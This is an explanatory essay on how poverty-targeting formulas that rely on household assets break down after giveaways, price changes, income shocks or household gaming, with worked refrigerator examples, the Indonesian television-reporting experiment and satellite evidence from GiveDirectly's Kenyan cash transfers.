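# How subsidies, policy changes and new technology break asset-based predictors of poverty, and how the break can be detected

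## How household possessions are used to estimate poverty

Asset-based poverty estimation means judging how poor a household is from things an interviewer can see or quickly ask about, such as the roof material, the number of people who share the home, or whether there is a refrigerator. Governments in low- and middle-income countries use it to decide who receives cash transfers or subsidised health insurance, and researchers use it to compare health and schooling between richer and poorer families. The target they want to estimate is usually the household's consumption, which is the value of everything its members eat, use and pay for, divided by the number of members. Instead of measuring consumption directly, they record proxy features, which are easy to observe and tend to correlate with it.

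The method works only as long as the relationship between possessions and poverty stays the same. If a government gives away refrigerators, or a manufacturer lowers their price, owning one may no longer indicate the same level of poverty. An official can't tell from the estimate alone that this has happened.

### Why nobody simply looks up incomes

In a rich country, the tax office has records of what most people earn, and a benefits agency can check an application against them. This check, called a means test, fails where most people farm for themselves or work informally, because no employer reports their wages and, as the poverty case study *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) notes, reliable income data are scarce and costly to obtain. Asking people what they earn does not help much. *Making the Demographic and Health Surveys Wealth Index Comparable* (Rutstein and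 Staveteig, 2014) explains that large health surveys do not try because incomes vary by season and month, people misreport them, and the interview is already long.

Economists generally prefer consumption to income as a measure of living standards because it is steadier. A farming family, for example, eats all year on one harvest. Measuring consumption takes a long interview in which the family recalls, item by item, what it bought, grew and ate. Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023) collected figures on the cost in *Moving targets*, a study of how poverty formulas age. The least expensive consumption survey they found, in Kyrgyzstan, cost $245,784 for 5,016 households, or about $49 each. Recording roofs, appliances and family members cost between $2.62 and $12 per household in the countries for which they found figures.

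Besides the expense, there is a problem of incentives. Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* that if a government paid benefits according to reported consumption, people would have a reason to report less of it. An official visiting a home can check its roof but not what the household ate last month.

In machine learning, a label is a direct measurement of the quantity being predicted, which here is a household's consumption. National surveys produce labels for a few thousand households, but nearly everyone else in a poor country has none.

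### The wealth index

One response is to use a wealth index, a weighted sum of a household's possessions and housing features that requires no labels. The best-known one comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys, a long-running international series of household surveys on health and fertility. Interviewers asked about floors, water and toilets because these were linked to disease, and in the late 1990s analysts saw that the same answers could separate richer homes from poorer ones. Their early weights were improvised. One scale gave a car three points and counted a refrigerator the same as electricity. Deon Filmer and Lant Pritchett at the World Bank then used principal component analysis to set the weights, and the surveys adopted their method.

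Principal component analysis searches for the weighted sum of the items that spreads the surveyed households out as far as possible, while keeping the overall size of the weights fixed. Items that turn up together in the same homes, such as a flush toilet, a refrigerator and a car, get large weights, and an item that turns up independently of all the others gets a weight near zero. The score of a household is then

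score = w₁ × (x₁ − m₁)/s₁ + w₂ × (x₂ − m₂)/s₂ + …

where x₁ is 1 if the household has the first item and 0 if it does not, m₁ is the share of surveyed households that have it, s₁ is the standard deviation of x₁, and w₁ is the weight.

The calculation uses no data on consumption. The weight on a refrigerator depends entirely on what else refrigerator owners tend to have. Analysts interpret the score as a measure of wealth because they suppose that wealth is the main reason some homes have all of these things and others have none. That is usually a fair guess, but there are other explanations, most obviously access to electricity. A prosperous farmer who lives off the grid has no use for a refrigerator. To correct for this bias towards cities, the survey staff now calculate separate urban and rural indexes, in which land and livestock can count, and join the two through a set of items common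 to both.

The scores are also relative, because each survey's index is scaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A family in the top fifth of a very poor country may still be poor by any absolute standard, and the average score would stay at zero even if every home acquired more goods. Rutstein and Staveteig describe an exception in Peru, where analysts reused the items, weights and cut-off points of the 2000 survey for the rounds of 2004 to 2008. By 2008 the "quintiles" no longer each held a fifth of the population. Reusing the 2000 index makes the years comparable, provided a given possession indicated the same standard of living in 2008 as in 2000.

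### The proxy means test

A proxy means test predicts consumption, so it needs consumption data as labels. The method began in Chile, according to *Targeting the Poorest* (Kidd and Wylde, 2011), a critical assessment for the Australian aid agency. Grosh, Leite and colleagues (2022) explain its appeal in Latin America in the World Bank book *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*. Inequality was high and budgets were tight, so governments wanted to pick out individual households, but too many people worked informally for a means test to work. Colombia and Mexico were among the early users. The method later spread to the Philippines and many African countries, some of which had far less inequality and much lower incomes than the countries where it started.

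Building and using an asset-based predictor of poverty takes two datasets, a sample survey and a registry. The survey records the proxy features and consumption of a representative group of households, usually 5,000 to 20,000. A statistician uses this training data to fit a formula that estimates consumption from the features. Officials then apply the formula to the registry, which lists every household that might be eligible for a benefit. The registry holds perhaps 10 to 50 characteristics of each household but does not record consumption.

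The formula is normally a regression of the logarithm of consumption per person on household characteristics: the computer chooses the weights that bring the predictions as close as possible, in squared error, to the consumption that the survey measured. Here is a small one, with invented numbers, for consumption in dollars per person per day:

log(consumption) = 1.30 − 0.12 × (number of members) + 0.30 × (metal roof) + 0.45 × (refrigerator)

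For a family of six with a metal roof and no refrigerator, the sum is 1.30 − 0.72 + 0.30 = 0.88, and undoing the logarithm gives a predicted consumption of $2.41 a day. If the programme accepts everyone below $2.50, the family gets the benefit. If the same family had a refrigerator, the sum would be 1.33 and predicted consumption would be $3.78, so the family would not qualify. Because the formula works in logarithms, each feature multiplies the prediction. The refrigerator raises it by 57 percent regardless of the home's other features or how the family got the refrigerator.

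Real formulas use more features, typically between 10 and 30 according to Kidd and Wylde. Statisticians commonly choose them by adding one at a time until the predictions stop improving on households set aside for testing. Some designers then turn the result into a short scorecard, with questions such as "What material is your roof made out of?", an example from *Household poverty classification in data-scarce environments* (2017).

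Surveying a household's consumption costs more than registering the household, but filling a registry costs far more in total because it covers many more households. Aiken and colleagues estimate about $31 million for a full sweep of households in the median country, compared with $1.3 million for a consumption survey to refit the formula. *Global Insights on Social Registries* (Guven, Yeachuri and Almenfi, 2025) found an average registry cost of $9.56 per household across the countries that provided figures, ranging from $0.81 in Laos to $25 in Mauritania. Some of these registries are static, meaning that enumerators fill them in one large campaign and then close them until the next. Others are dynamic, meaning that families can register at any time or the system draws on other government databases.

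### How often the formula is wrong

A targeting error is either an exclusion error, where the programme leaves out a poor household, or an inclusion error, where it admits a household that is not poor. Kidd and Wylde measure exclusion errors as a share of eligible households and inclusion errors as a share of selected households. They set the number of eligible households equal to the number of places, so every poor household left out frees a place for one that is not poor, and the two error rates are equal.

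They applied such formulas to survey data from Bangladesh, Indonesia, Rwanda and Sri Lanka. The error rate was 44 to 55 percent when there were places for the poorest 20 percent of households, and 57 to 71 percent when there were places for the poorest 10 percent. In a district of 1,000 households and 200 places, an error rate of 50 percent means that 100 of the 200 poorest households get nothing. Error rates are lower for programmes that reach more people. Aiken and colleagues report an average of 37 percent across six countries for a programme that covers 30 percent of households.

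Kidd and Wylde conclude that the test selects beneficiaries rather arbitrarily, more like a rationing device than a measurement. That seems too harsh on the statistics. A lottery with places for a fifth of the population would have an error rate of 80 percent, so the formula removes a good part of the avoidable error, though this doesn't help the poor families it still excludes. Using surveys from 23 countries, Sahoo and colleagues calculate that transfers based on observable characteristics could reduce extreme poverty to 1 percent at 19 percent of the cost of a universal basic income set at the poverty line. The same transfers cost 5.5 times as much as they would if governments could observe everyone's living standards perfectly.

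All these errors are present even when the survey is new and the registry is accurate, because possessions track consumption only loosely and the surveys themselves have flaws. Any later change in what possessions indicate can add further error.

### Phone records and satellite images

Newer predictors replace the enumerator's visit with existing data, such as phone companies' logs of calls, texts and top-ups. Richer people use their phones differently from poorer people, and a model can learn the difference from these logs. The logs provide a couple of thousand proxy features instead of thirty, but the model still has to be trained on a survey, and its predictions depend heavily on what that survey measured.

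Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, matched phone records to survey answers in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo, with samples of 528 to 5,469 people. They trained models to predict several measures and tested them on people left out of the training data, using the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The correlation for an asset index ranged from 0.20 in a single rural province of Afghanistan to 0.59 in Togo. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.54 for consumption and was close to zero for income wherever they could test it.

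A developer who wants a model that scores well therefore has a reason to train it on an asset index. But such a model predicts possessions, which are themselves proxies, and it is linked to consumption only through them. If possessions stopped tracking consumption, the model could still predict possessions as accurately as before, and a test against the asset index would not detect the problem.

Satellite models mostly estimate the wealth of places. Researchers pair images of night lights, roofs and roads with survey averages for the same villages or grid squares. Some models are trained on average consumption. Many are trained on the wealth index of the Demographic and Health Surveys, which is available for many countries, and these are connected with consumption only indirectly, as are phone models trained on assets. An image can also show a few features of a single dwelling, such as a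 thatched roof, which the charity GiveDirectly at first used to choose recipients of its cash transfers. GiveDirectly later added further criteria, and Grosh and colleagues know of no other cash programme that relied on such a feature alone. Much of the accuracy of satellite maps comes from distinguishing towns from countryside. Aiken and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that accuracy drops substantially within either one.

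### The scale of use, and what every predictor assumes

The usual estimate is that more than fifty low- and middle-income countries, with over a billion inhabitants in total, use proxy means tests. *Moving targets*, by Aiken and colleagues, credits this figure to the economist Armando Barrientos. Fifty looks like a safe minimum, but the figure may be old. Barrientos led the project behind a dataset of social assistance programmes that covers 2000 to 2015, according to the University of Manchester's *About the Social Assistance Explorer*. If the figure comes from that dataset, it misses a decade of adoption. *A very poor means test?*, from the French development economics centre CERDI, lists Indonesia, Pakistan, Mexico and the Philippines as users, along with at least 20 African countries. Guven and colleagues count 62 countries with social registries, which hold data on over 1.1 billion people,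 but some of those countries use the registries for other kinds of test.

Grosh and colleagues found that 31 percent of social assistance programmes that assess households one by one use a proxy means test, and 62 percent use a means test. Their database has gaps, and it gives a small programme the same weight as a national one.

Whatever the features and target, the people who run these systems fit a relation in one group of households and apply it to other households later. The literature seldom discusses this step. *Predicting Poverty* (2025) observes that work on proxy means tests implicitly assumes that the people being scored are a random draw from the population on which the model was fitted. In the formula above, this means a family of six with a metal roof and a refrigerator must still consume, on average, what such families consumed at the time of the survey. A rise in refrigerator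 ownership need not do harm by itself, as long as owners are still as much better off than their neighbours as they were in the survey. Accuracy does decline over time, and *Moving targets*, by Aiken and colleagues, estimates that targeting error rises by 1.7 percentage points a year. A registry contains no labels, so officials who use it to score households cannot check whether the relation still holds and have to assume that it does.

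## How someone else's action changes what an asset says about wealth

Two things can change between the survey used to train a poverty formula and the day officials apply the formula to a registry. Let X be a household's proxy features and Y the target, here whether the household is poor. The first thing that can change is P(X), how common each set of features is, such as the share of households that own a refrigerator. The second is P(Y | X), the distribution of the target among households with the same features, such as the share of refrigerator owners who are poor. A fitted formula estimates P(Y | X). If 10 percent of refrigerator owners are poor, a prediction of 10 percent is right for them whether they make up a tenth of the country or nine tenths.

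Statisticians call a change in P(X) alone covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then used on cartoons. The cartoons look different from the photographs, but the correct label for any given picture stays the same. A change in P(Y | X) is called concept shift. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) uses that term only when P(X) stays the same, while *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) allows P(X) to change as well. The broader usage suits poverty data, because many events that change what owning a refrigerator indicates about wealth also change how many people own one. Decoupling is a change in P(Y | X), with or without a change in P(X).

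*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) points out that a statistician may have to refit a formula after covariate shift even when P(Y | X) is constant, because a formula fitted to limited data can be accurate where the data were plentiful and inaccurate elsewhere. If only 2 percent of surveyed households had a washing machine, the weight on washing machines is estimated from very few homes. If no surveyed household had one, there is no earlier P(Y | X) for washing-machine owners to compare with the present one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of concept shift is ill-defined in that situation and proposes a replacement.

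### A thousand households and their refrigerators

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 households, 400 are poor. Forty of the poor households own a refrigerator, and so do 360 of the other 600. Since 40 of the 400 owners and 360 of the 600 non-owners are poor, a predictor trained on these households gives every owner a 10 percent chance of being poor and every non-owner a 60 percent chance. These chances add up to 400 poor households, which is the correct total.

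Suppose first that the economy grows. Half of the non-owners buy a refrigerator, including 180 previously poor households and 120 others. Of the 180, 150 can buy one because they have escaped poverty. There are now 700 owners, of whom 70 are poor, and 300 non-owners, of whom 180 are poor. The poverty rates are still 10 percent among owners and 60 percent among non-owners. P(X) has changed a lot but P(Y | X) has not, so the old predictor gives the right total of 250 poor households.

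If a government gives refrigerators to 252 of the 360 poor households that had none at the start, nobody's income changes. But 292 of the 652 owners are now poor, or 45 percent, compared with 108 of the 348 non-owners, or 31 percent. Owning a refrigerator is now evidence that a household is poor, when before it was evidence that it was not.

A fall in prices has a milder effect. Refrigerator owners are still less likely to be poor than non-owners, but the gap is smaller. If half of all non-owners, poor and non-poor alike, buy cheaper refrigerators and incomes stay the same, 220 of 700 owners are poor, or 31 percent. The share among non-owners is still 60 percent, because equal proportions of poor and non-poor households left that group.

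Finally, suppose a drought or a recession makes a quarter of the non-poor households poor, but refrigerator ownership stays the same. That adds 90 poor households among the owners and 60 among the non-owners. The poor share rises to 32.5 percent of owners and 70 percent of non-owners, although no entry in the registry has changed.

| | Owners | Poor owners | Non-owners | Poor non-owners | Poor households predicted | Poor households in fact |
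|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the survey | 400 | 40 (10%) | 600 | 360 (60%) | 400 | 400 |
| Growth | 700 | 70 (10%) | 300 | 180 (60%) | 250 | 250 |
| Giveaway | 652 | 292 (45%) | 348 | 108 (31%) | 274 | 400 |
| Price fall | 700 | 220 (31%) | 300 | 180 (60%) | 250 | 400 |
| Income shock | 400 | 130 (32.5%) | 600 | 420 (70%) | 400 | 550 |

Growth and the price fall both result in 700 owners and a prediction of 250 poor households. That prediction is right after growth but 150 households too low after the price fall.

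The damage to a benefit programme depends on which event occurred. Suppose the programme pays every household without a refrigerator. At the time of the survey, it reaches 360 of the 400 poor households, and 40 percent of recipients are not poor. After the giveaway, it reaches 108 of the 400, and 69 percent of recipients are not poor, which is worse than the 60 percent a lottery would give. After the price fall, it reaches 180 of the 400. After the income shock, it misses 130 poor households instead of 40, but the share of recipients who are not poor falls from 40 to 30 percent, so an auditor who visited only recipients would think targeting had improved.

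Exclusion errors can also rise without any decoupling. After growth, the rule misses 70 of 250 poor households, or 28 percent, compared with 10 percent at the time of the survey, because a larger share of the remaining poor own refrigerators. Each individual prediction is still as good as it was before.

### Acting on the asset, its price or income

The three harmful events act at different points in the chain of causes. People buy refrigerators because they have money, and owning one rarely makes them rich, so a predictor that estimates wealth from refrigerators infers a cause from its effect. Schölkopf and colleagues call this anticausal prediction and compare it to reading handwriting, where the intention to write a 7 produces the marks on the paper and the reader infers the intention from the marks.

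In a system of this kind, they argue, the causal mechanism is P(X | Y), which here means the rates at which poor and non-poor households own refrigerators. P(Y | X) follows from those rates and the poverty rate by Bayes' rule:

P(poor | owner) = P(owner | poor) × P(poor) / P(owner)

At the time of the survey, this is 0.10 × 0.40 / 0.40 = 0.10. If any term on the right changes and the others do not offset the change, the predictor is wrong.

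The giveaway acts on the asset itself, raising ownership among the poor from 10 to 73 percent and leaving ownership among the non-poor at 60 percent. The price fall acts on something else that influences purchases, so ownership rises in both groups, to 55 percent among the poor and 80 percent among the non-poor. The shock acts on income alone, raising the poverty rate from 40 to 55 percent. This would change P(Y | X) even if families immediately bought or sold refrigerators to match their new incomes. In that case, ownership would be 10 percent among the poor and 60 percent among the non-poor, and 17 percent of owners would be poor. In the example, 32.5 percent of owners are poor, because families that have just lost income keep the refrigerators they already owned.

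Lenders face the same problem. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as the common example of concept shift, because the same borrower can become a different risk when the interest rate changes.

Because asset-based formulas predict income from its effects, one possible remedy is to use causes of income, such as schooling, instead. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) describes the invariance property behind this idea. If analysts predict Y from its direct causes X, P(Y | X) stays the same under interventions on other variables, but if they predict Y from its effects, it may not. For example, giving away refrigerators does not change how schooling relates to poverty. But the property does not cover actions on Y itself, such as the income shock. When a region's main employer closes, its well-schooled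 workers become poor too, and a formula based on schooling is as wrong as one based on refrigerators. Causes and effects are also harder to separate in practice. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that no unobserved factor influences both variables, but a new power line can both raise incomes and make refrigerators useful.

Statisticians who build proxy means tests normally choose features for how well they predict, without asking which are causes. *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (2017) shows how this can fail, using the example of predicting a measurement in mice that have received a drug from a relation learned in untreated mice. The drug doesn't change the target's relation to one feature, but it does change the target's relation to a second feature and to the two features together. Selecting features only by how well they predict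 in untreated mice can therefore give arbitrarily bad predictions after treatment, and more data from untreated mice does not help.

Sometimes an asset-based predictor breaks because the survey left out a question. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in P(Y | X) are prevalent in tabular data because of missing variables and hidden confounders. In the giveaway, the missing variable is how the household got its refrigerator. If enumerators asked whether each household had bought one, the 400 buyers would still include 40 poor households and the other 600 households would still include 360, as they did in the survey. After the price fall, that question would be useless because the new owners also bought theirs.

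No general method can replace this kind of local knowledge. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* notes that a model cannot be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between features and labels, because those changes come from outside the learning procedure.

### Households that try to influence their score

In all three events, the link breaks without anyone trying to deceive the programme. In *Learning under random distributional shifts*, Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023) argue that preparing for an adversary, as much of the research on changing data does, is too pessimistic for many social predictions. One example is predicting how asylum seekers will fare in different places, where the relation changes through many small social and economic causes. In their model, the error from a shift is roughly the strength of the shift multiplied by the variation in outcomes that the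 features leave unexplained. The unexplained part reflects causes that nobody recorded, and those can change too. By this reasoning, asset-based predictors are very vulnerable to shifts, because possessions track consumption only loosely. But the model also assumes that shifts average out to zero, whereas a giveaway or a long fall in prices consistently raises the share of owners who are poor.

Gaming means that the people being scored change their features, or their answers, to get a better result. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model a statistician who publishes a linear formula and people who then alter their features, at some cost, to raise their scores. Suppose that a feature has weight β and that altering it by an amount a costs ca²/2, where c is a constant. Each person's best choice is a = β/c, which raises the score by β²/c. Because everybody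 makes the same alteration, the statistician can correct the predictions by adding up these increases over all the features and subtracting the total from the formula's constant term.

The correction works because the statistician knows what people want and what they lose by cheating. It doesn't help with a giveaway, which reaches only some households and has nothing to do with the weights in the formula. Gaming and giveaways also cause opposite errors. A family that wants a benefit tries to look poorer than it is, so gaming lets in households that are not poor, while a giveaway shuts out poor ones. If 100 of the 360 non-poor owners in the example hide their refrigerators, the registry shows 300 owners and 700 non-owners, and the predictor's estimate is 450 poor households when there are 400. After the giveaway, the estimate is 274.

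Indonesia has provided an unusually good test of how much gaming takes place. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment run with the government during its 2015 targeting census, in which enumerators visited 25 million households to determine who could receive benefits. The researchers randomly chose which two extra questions enumerators would ask in each of the country's 34 provinces. The first was about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms, and the second was about either active SIM cards or a modern toilet. A family asked about televisions could guess that owning one would count against it. Officials never used the added questions to select anyone, but they kept the formula secret, so families could not know this.

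About six months later, interviewers for a separate national survey asked some 290,000 households across the country about all four items. Where the census had included the television question, reported ownership of flat-screen televisions was 1.7 percentage points (15 percent) lower. To check whether families had stopped buying televisions or were just not reporting them, Banerjee and colleagues obtained monthly sales figures from a market research firm that covers 85 to 90 percent of the market. Sales would have had to fall by 61 percent to explain the gap, and they did not fall measurably. The researchers conclude that at least 96 percent of the drop came from a change in what people reported. A year later the gap had disappeared.

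The other three questions had no detectable effect. A television can be hidden under a tarpaulin, but an enumerator who walks through a house can count its rooms. The researchers estimated that denying ownership of a television would also have raised many owners' chance of receiving a benefit by 12 percentage points, more than a false answer to any other question.

The evidence that purchases did not change is strong, because the sales figures do not depend on what families say. The evidence on reporting is somewhat weaker, because it survives a correction for testing four questions at once only when the analysis includes control variables from earlier surveys. The experiment also involved only one question in a long list, and the formula was secret. People may change their behavior more in response to simple, well-known rules. When England and Scotland taxed houses by their windows, owners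 boarded the windows up. Still, if actual refrigerator ownership rises or falls sharply under a formula like Indonesia's, an analyst has better reason to suspect a subsidy or a price change than families adjusting their purchases to the test.

Misreporting also appeared in a survey that isn't used to choose beneficiaries. Indonesia calculates poverty rates from such surveys, and statisticians fit proxy means tests on them, so misreporting can distort the tests' training data as well as the registry.

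The programme can also break the link between assets and poverty by lifting recipients out of poverty. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* shows that introducing a predictor into a decision can itself cause concept shift, even when P(X) stays the same. If cash payments to the 600 non-owners in the example lift 90 of them out of poverty, the share who are poor falls from 60 to 45 percent, and the old formula overstates their poverty. The operator causes this change, which distinguishes it from gaming and outside interventions.

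### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, a well-documented failure outside poverty measurement, shows how a provider's routine changes can affect a predictor's estimates. The service used the volume of certain web searches to estimate what share of doctor visits in the United States were for flu-like illness. Google's engineers had trained it on official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. It overestimated that share in 100 of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013, and in early 2013 its estimates were more than double the official ones.

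Google Flu Trends's errors came partly from the original fit. Its engineers had searched 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points, so some terms probably matched by chance or followed the winter instead of the flu. An early version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came out of season. The poor original fit is enough to explain that miss, without any later change.

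The long run of overestimates probably has another cause. In June 2011 Google began to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. A person with a cough was then more likely to search for flu treatments. Searches for treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the service's errors. The evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the full list of 45 terms behind the estimates. But the main alternative explanation, a panic in the news media, does not easily account for two years of error.

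"The Parable of Google Flu" calls a provider's changes to its own product "blue team" dynamics and users' attempts to manipulate the data "red team" dynamics, as when political campaigns make a candidate trend on Twitter. Nobody appears to have manipulated Google Flu Trends. The change in the search engine resembles the price fall in the refrigerator example, because it made a behaviour easier for the sick and the healthy alike and so made that behaviour weaker evidence of sickness. But Google ran both the search engine and the predictor, so the staff who altered the search page for commercial reasons could in principle have warned those who ran the predictor. A ministry that scores households may never hear what a manufacturer plans to charge.

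The CDC also continued to publish its figures, usually about two weeks late, and these served as labels that made the failure visible. Combining them with the search data cut the average error from 0.486 to 0.232. Poverty registries have no comparable stream of labels.

### What the Lucas critique and Goodhart's law cover

Economists have two well-known warnings about statistical relations that fail. Each covers only some of the cases in which a proxy stops working, though people often apply both to all of them.

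In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas criticised the large models that governments used to compare policies. These models predict the next state of the economy from its present state, the government's policy and parameters estimated from past data. Lucas objected that the parameters reflect the decisions of households and firms, who do what is best for them given what they expect. When the policy changes, their decisions change, and so do the parameters. A model can therefore forecast well for years under one policy and still be useless for judging a new one. By the same logic, a poverty formula's accuracy on surveyed households that were not used to fit it is no evidence of how accurate it will be after a subsidy.

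Lucas gave the example of a tax credit for investment. Other economists had estimated its effect as though firms expected it to last forever, but firms that expect it to disappear will hurry to invest while they can. Lucas calculated that a credit that comes and goes could have about seven times the estimated effect in an extreme case, and about 4.5 times if it was typically absent for five years and then available for one.

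Of the three refrigerator cases, the price fall fits the Lucas critique best, because the link between owning a refrigerator and wealth changes through families' own choices. The fit is still only partial. If families buy a refrigerator as soon as it costs less than a month's income, both before and after the price fall, their decision rule is stable and the predictor fails only because it leaves out the price. The critique applies fully when the rule itself changes, for instance when families put off buying because they expect a subsidy next year. Lucas notes that not all drift in a model's parameters comes from changed decisions, and names technological change in production as another source. In the giveaway, the families that receive refrigerators hardly make a decision, so the critique concerns only their neighbours, who may stop buying in the hope of the next handout.

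Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes", so it applies only when somebody is using the pattern to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) includes this condition in its definition of a Goodhart effect, which occurs when optimisation destroys the relation between what the optimiser wants and the proxy for it.

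Whether a giveaway meets that condition depends on the motive. If a ministry hands out refrigerators to raise the wealth index and so show that living standards have risen, it is doing what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. If an electricity company hands out the same refrigerators to save power, the poverty rates are still 45 percent among owners and 31 percent among non-owners, but the law does not apply because nobody has optimised the proxy. The law also does not apply when a manufacturer cuts prices to sell more refrigerators.

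Gaming is the clearest instance of Goodhart's law in poverty targeting. Manheim and Garrabrant class it as adversarial because the people who respond to the measure have their own aims. They also describe a regressional form, which occurs even if nothing in the world changes. From its first day, a programme that selects the households with the lowest scores also selects those whose scores are too low by accident, so its recipients are on average less poor than their scores suggest.

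More recent theory also focuses on optimisation. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study how the damage from optimising a proxy depends on the gap between proxy and goal, and they find that over-optimisation can occur when extreme gaps are relatively common. Such results describe the risk a ministry takes if it pushes hard on its own index. Neither Goodhart's law nor the Lucas critique covers the income shock, in which nobody optimises a proxy and no family changes how it decides about refrigerators, yet 550 households are poor while the predictor counts 400.

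## Subsidies and giveaways that put the asset in poor homes

A cash programme in rural Kenya changed what a tin roof indicates about wealth, and because the programme was a randomised trial, the change can be measured. Between 2014 and 2017, the charity GiveDirectly gave $1,000 each to thousands of households with thatched roofs. *Using Satellite Imagery and Deep Learning to Evaluate the Impact of Anti-Poverty Programs* (Huang, Hsiang and Gonzalez-Navarro, 2021) estimated from satellite images alone how much wealthier the recipients had become. The estimate based on building size was close to that of a household survey, but the estimate based on the area of tin roofing was almost twice as high.

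The trial covered 653 villages. GiveDirectly chose 328 of them at random and paid the eligible households there, about a third of the population, while eligible households in the other 325 villages received nothing. The payment was a lump sum worth about 75 percent of a household's yearly spending, and families could use it as they liked. Because the villages were chosen at random, a later difference between the two groups of eligible households is very probably an effect of the money. The economists who ran the trial also surveyed households in person, so the satellite estimates can be checked against the survey results.

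Huang and colleagues used images from about 2019, sharp enough to show objects 30 centimetres across. They trained a neural network to outline each building, and the last stage of training used 120 images of the area in which people had outlined the buildings by hand. In tests the network found 79 percent of the buildings, and 80 percent of its outlines were correct. The researchers sorted the roofs by colour into tin, thatch and paint and divided the area into squares about 100 metres wide. They compared squares that had equal numbers of eligible households but different numbers of recipients.

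Each $1,000 transfer added 7.9 square metres of building footprint (95 percent confidence interval 2.3 to 13.5) and 13.6 square metres of tin roof (9.6 to 17.6). Light at night did not change. As a check, the researchers simulated 100 lotteries on the same map, and the average effect was close to zero. Tin roofing grew by more than the total built area, so the area under other roofs must have shrunk by nearly 6 square metres per transfer, because families were replacing thatch as well as putting up new buildings.

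### From square metres to dollars

To turn these changes into estimates of wealth, Huang and colleagues used an Engel curve, which describes how much of a particular good households have or buy at each level of economic well-being. The familiar example is food, which takes a larger share of the budget in poorer families. For housing they fitted a straight line:

Q = α + βW

Here Q is the area of a household's buildings, W is its wealth, and β is the slope, or the extra area that goes with an extra dollar of wealth. If a programme raises Q, dividing the increase by β gives the rise in wealth that would normally accompany it.

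The researchers estimated β from 1,844 eligible households that received nothing. The survey recorded their assets, including houses, livestock, vehicles and furniture but not land. It valued a house at what the owner thought a similar one would cost to build, so a new roof counts as wealth in the survey too. Wealth figures are in dollars adjusted for Kenya's lower prices, which makes the $1,000 transfer worth $1,871.

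The published results imply a slope of about 18.6 square metres of footprint per $1,000 of wealth. Dividing 7.9 square metres by this slope gives a wealth gain of $425. For tin roofs, the slope is about 13.8 square metres per $1,000, and the same type of calculation gives $985.

| Measure | Change per transfer | Implied gain in wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Household survey | measured directly | $556 |
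| Building footprint | 7.9 m² more | $425 |
| Tin-roof area | 13.6 m² more | $985 |
| Night lights | none detectable | −$41 |

The footprint estimate is less precise than it looks. Its interval runs from $61 to $788, or from a ninth of the survey figure to 40 percent above it. Huang and colleagues describe the recovery of the programme's effect as accurate, which is fair for the central estimate but generous given how wide the interval is.

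The survey found that recipients of GiveDirectly's cash spent more on food and durable goods and had better houses, but few of these gains show up in night lights in a region with little electricity. Between 1992 and 2008, satellites recorded no light in more than 99 percent of the pixels covering Madagascar and Mozambique. The cash transfers could not have broken the link between night lights and wealth, because the lights hardly responded to wealth in the first place. But an evaluator relying on the lights would still have wrongly concluded that the money did nothing.

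Tin roofing increases with wealth, but it also responded to the programme itself. For a household that became $556 wealthier, the curve for unpaid households predicts 7.7 square metres of additional tin roof. The actual increase was 13.6, which leaves 5.9 square metres that the gain in wealth does not explain. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, because even the bottom of the interval for the roof effect would imply a wealth gain of about $695 if the slope were exactly right. Huang and colleagues also found that recipients had more tin-roofed buildings than unpaid households of the same wealth. P(Y | X) had therefore changed, since a given area of tin roof went with less wealth in homes that had received the cash. The results were similar when the researchers used yearly consumption instead of assets as the target.

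GiveDirectly gave households money, not roofs. Testing the relation on untreated households would not have revealed the problem in advance. The researchers compared the Engel curves of the thatched-roof households with those of wealthier households that did not qualify, and the curves were much alike over the range of wealth that the two groups shared. The relation held well across both kinds of household in the same villages, but it failed among the households that got the money.

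### Why the recipients bought so many roofs

Huang and colleagues think that the eligibility rule prompted families to buy new roofs. Villagers knew that GiveDirectly was looking for thatched roofs, so recipients who replaced theirs could show the charity that they had used the money well. If so, the payment worked as a "labelled" cash transfer, which has no conditions but which people associate with a purpose.

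A simpler possibility, which involves no signalling, is that a lump sum lets a household buy a whole roof at once. A tin roof is expensive and a tenth of one is little use, so a household that finds it hard to save or borrow may live under thatch for years even though it could afford a roof in instalments. A household with the same total wealth that received no lump sum may hold its wealth in goats and furniture, which it built up gradually, and so be less likely to have a tin roof.

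If lump sums favour large purchases in general, recipients should also have put up more buildings than their wealth would predict, and the footprint estimate should have been too high. It was instead below the survey figure, which somewhat supports the prompting explanation. But the interval includes values considerably above that figure, and a family may be able to build a shed largely with its own labour but has to pay cash for metal sheets. The trial cannot settle the question because every recipient qualified by having thatch and was paid in one sum. An experiment that paid some families monthly, or chose some of them by another criterion, could distinguish the two explanations.

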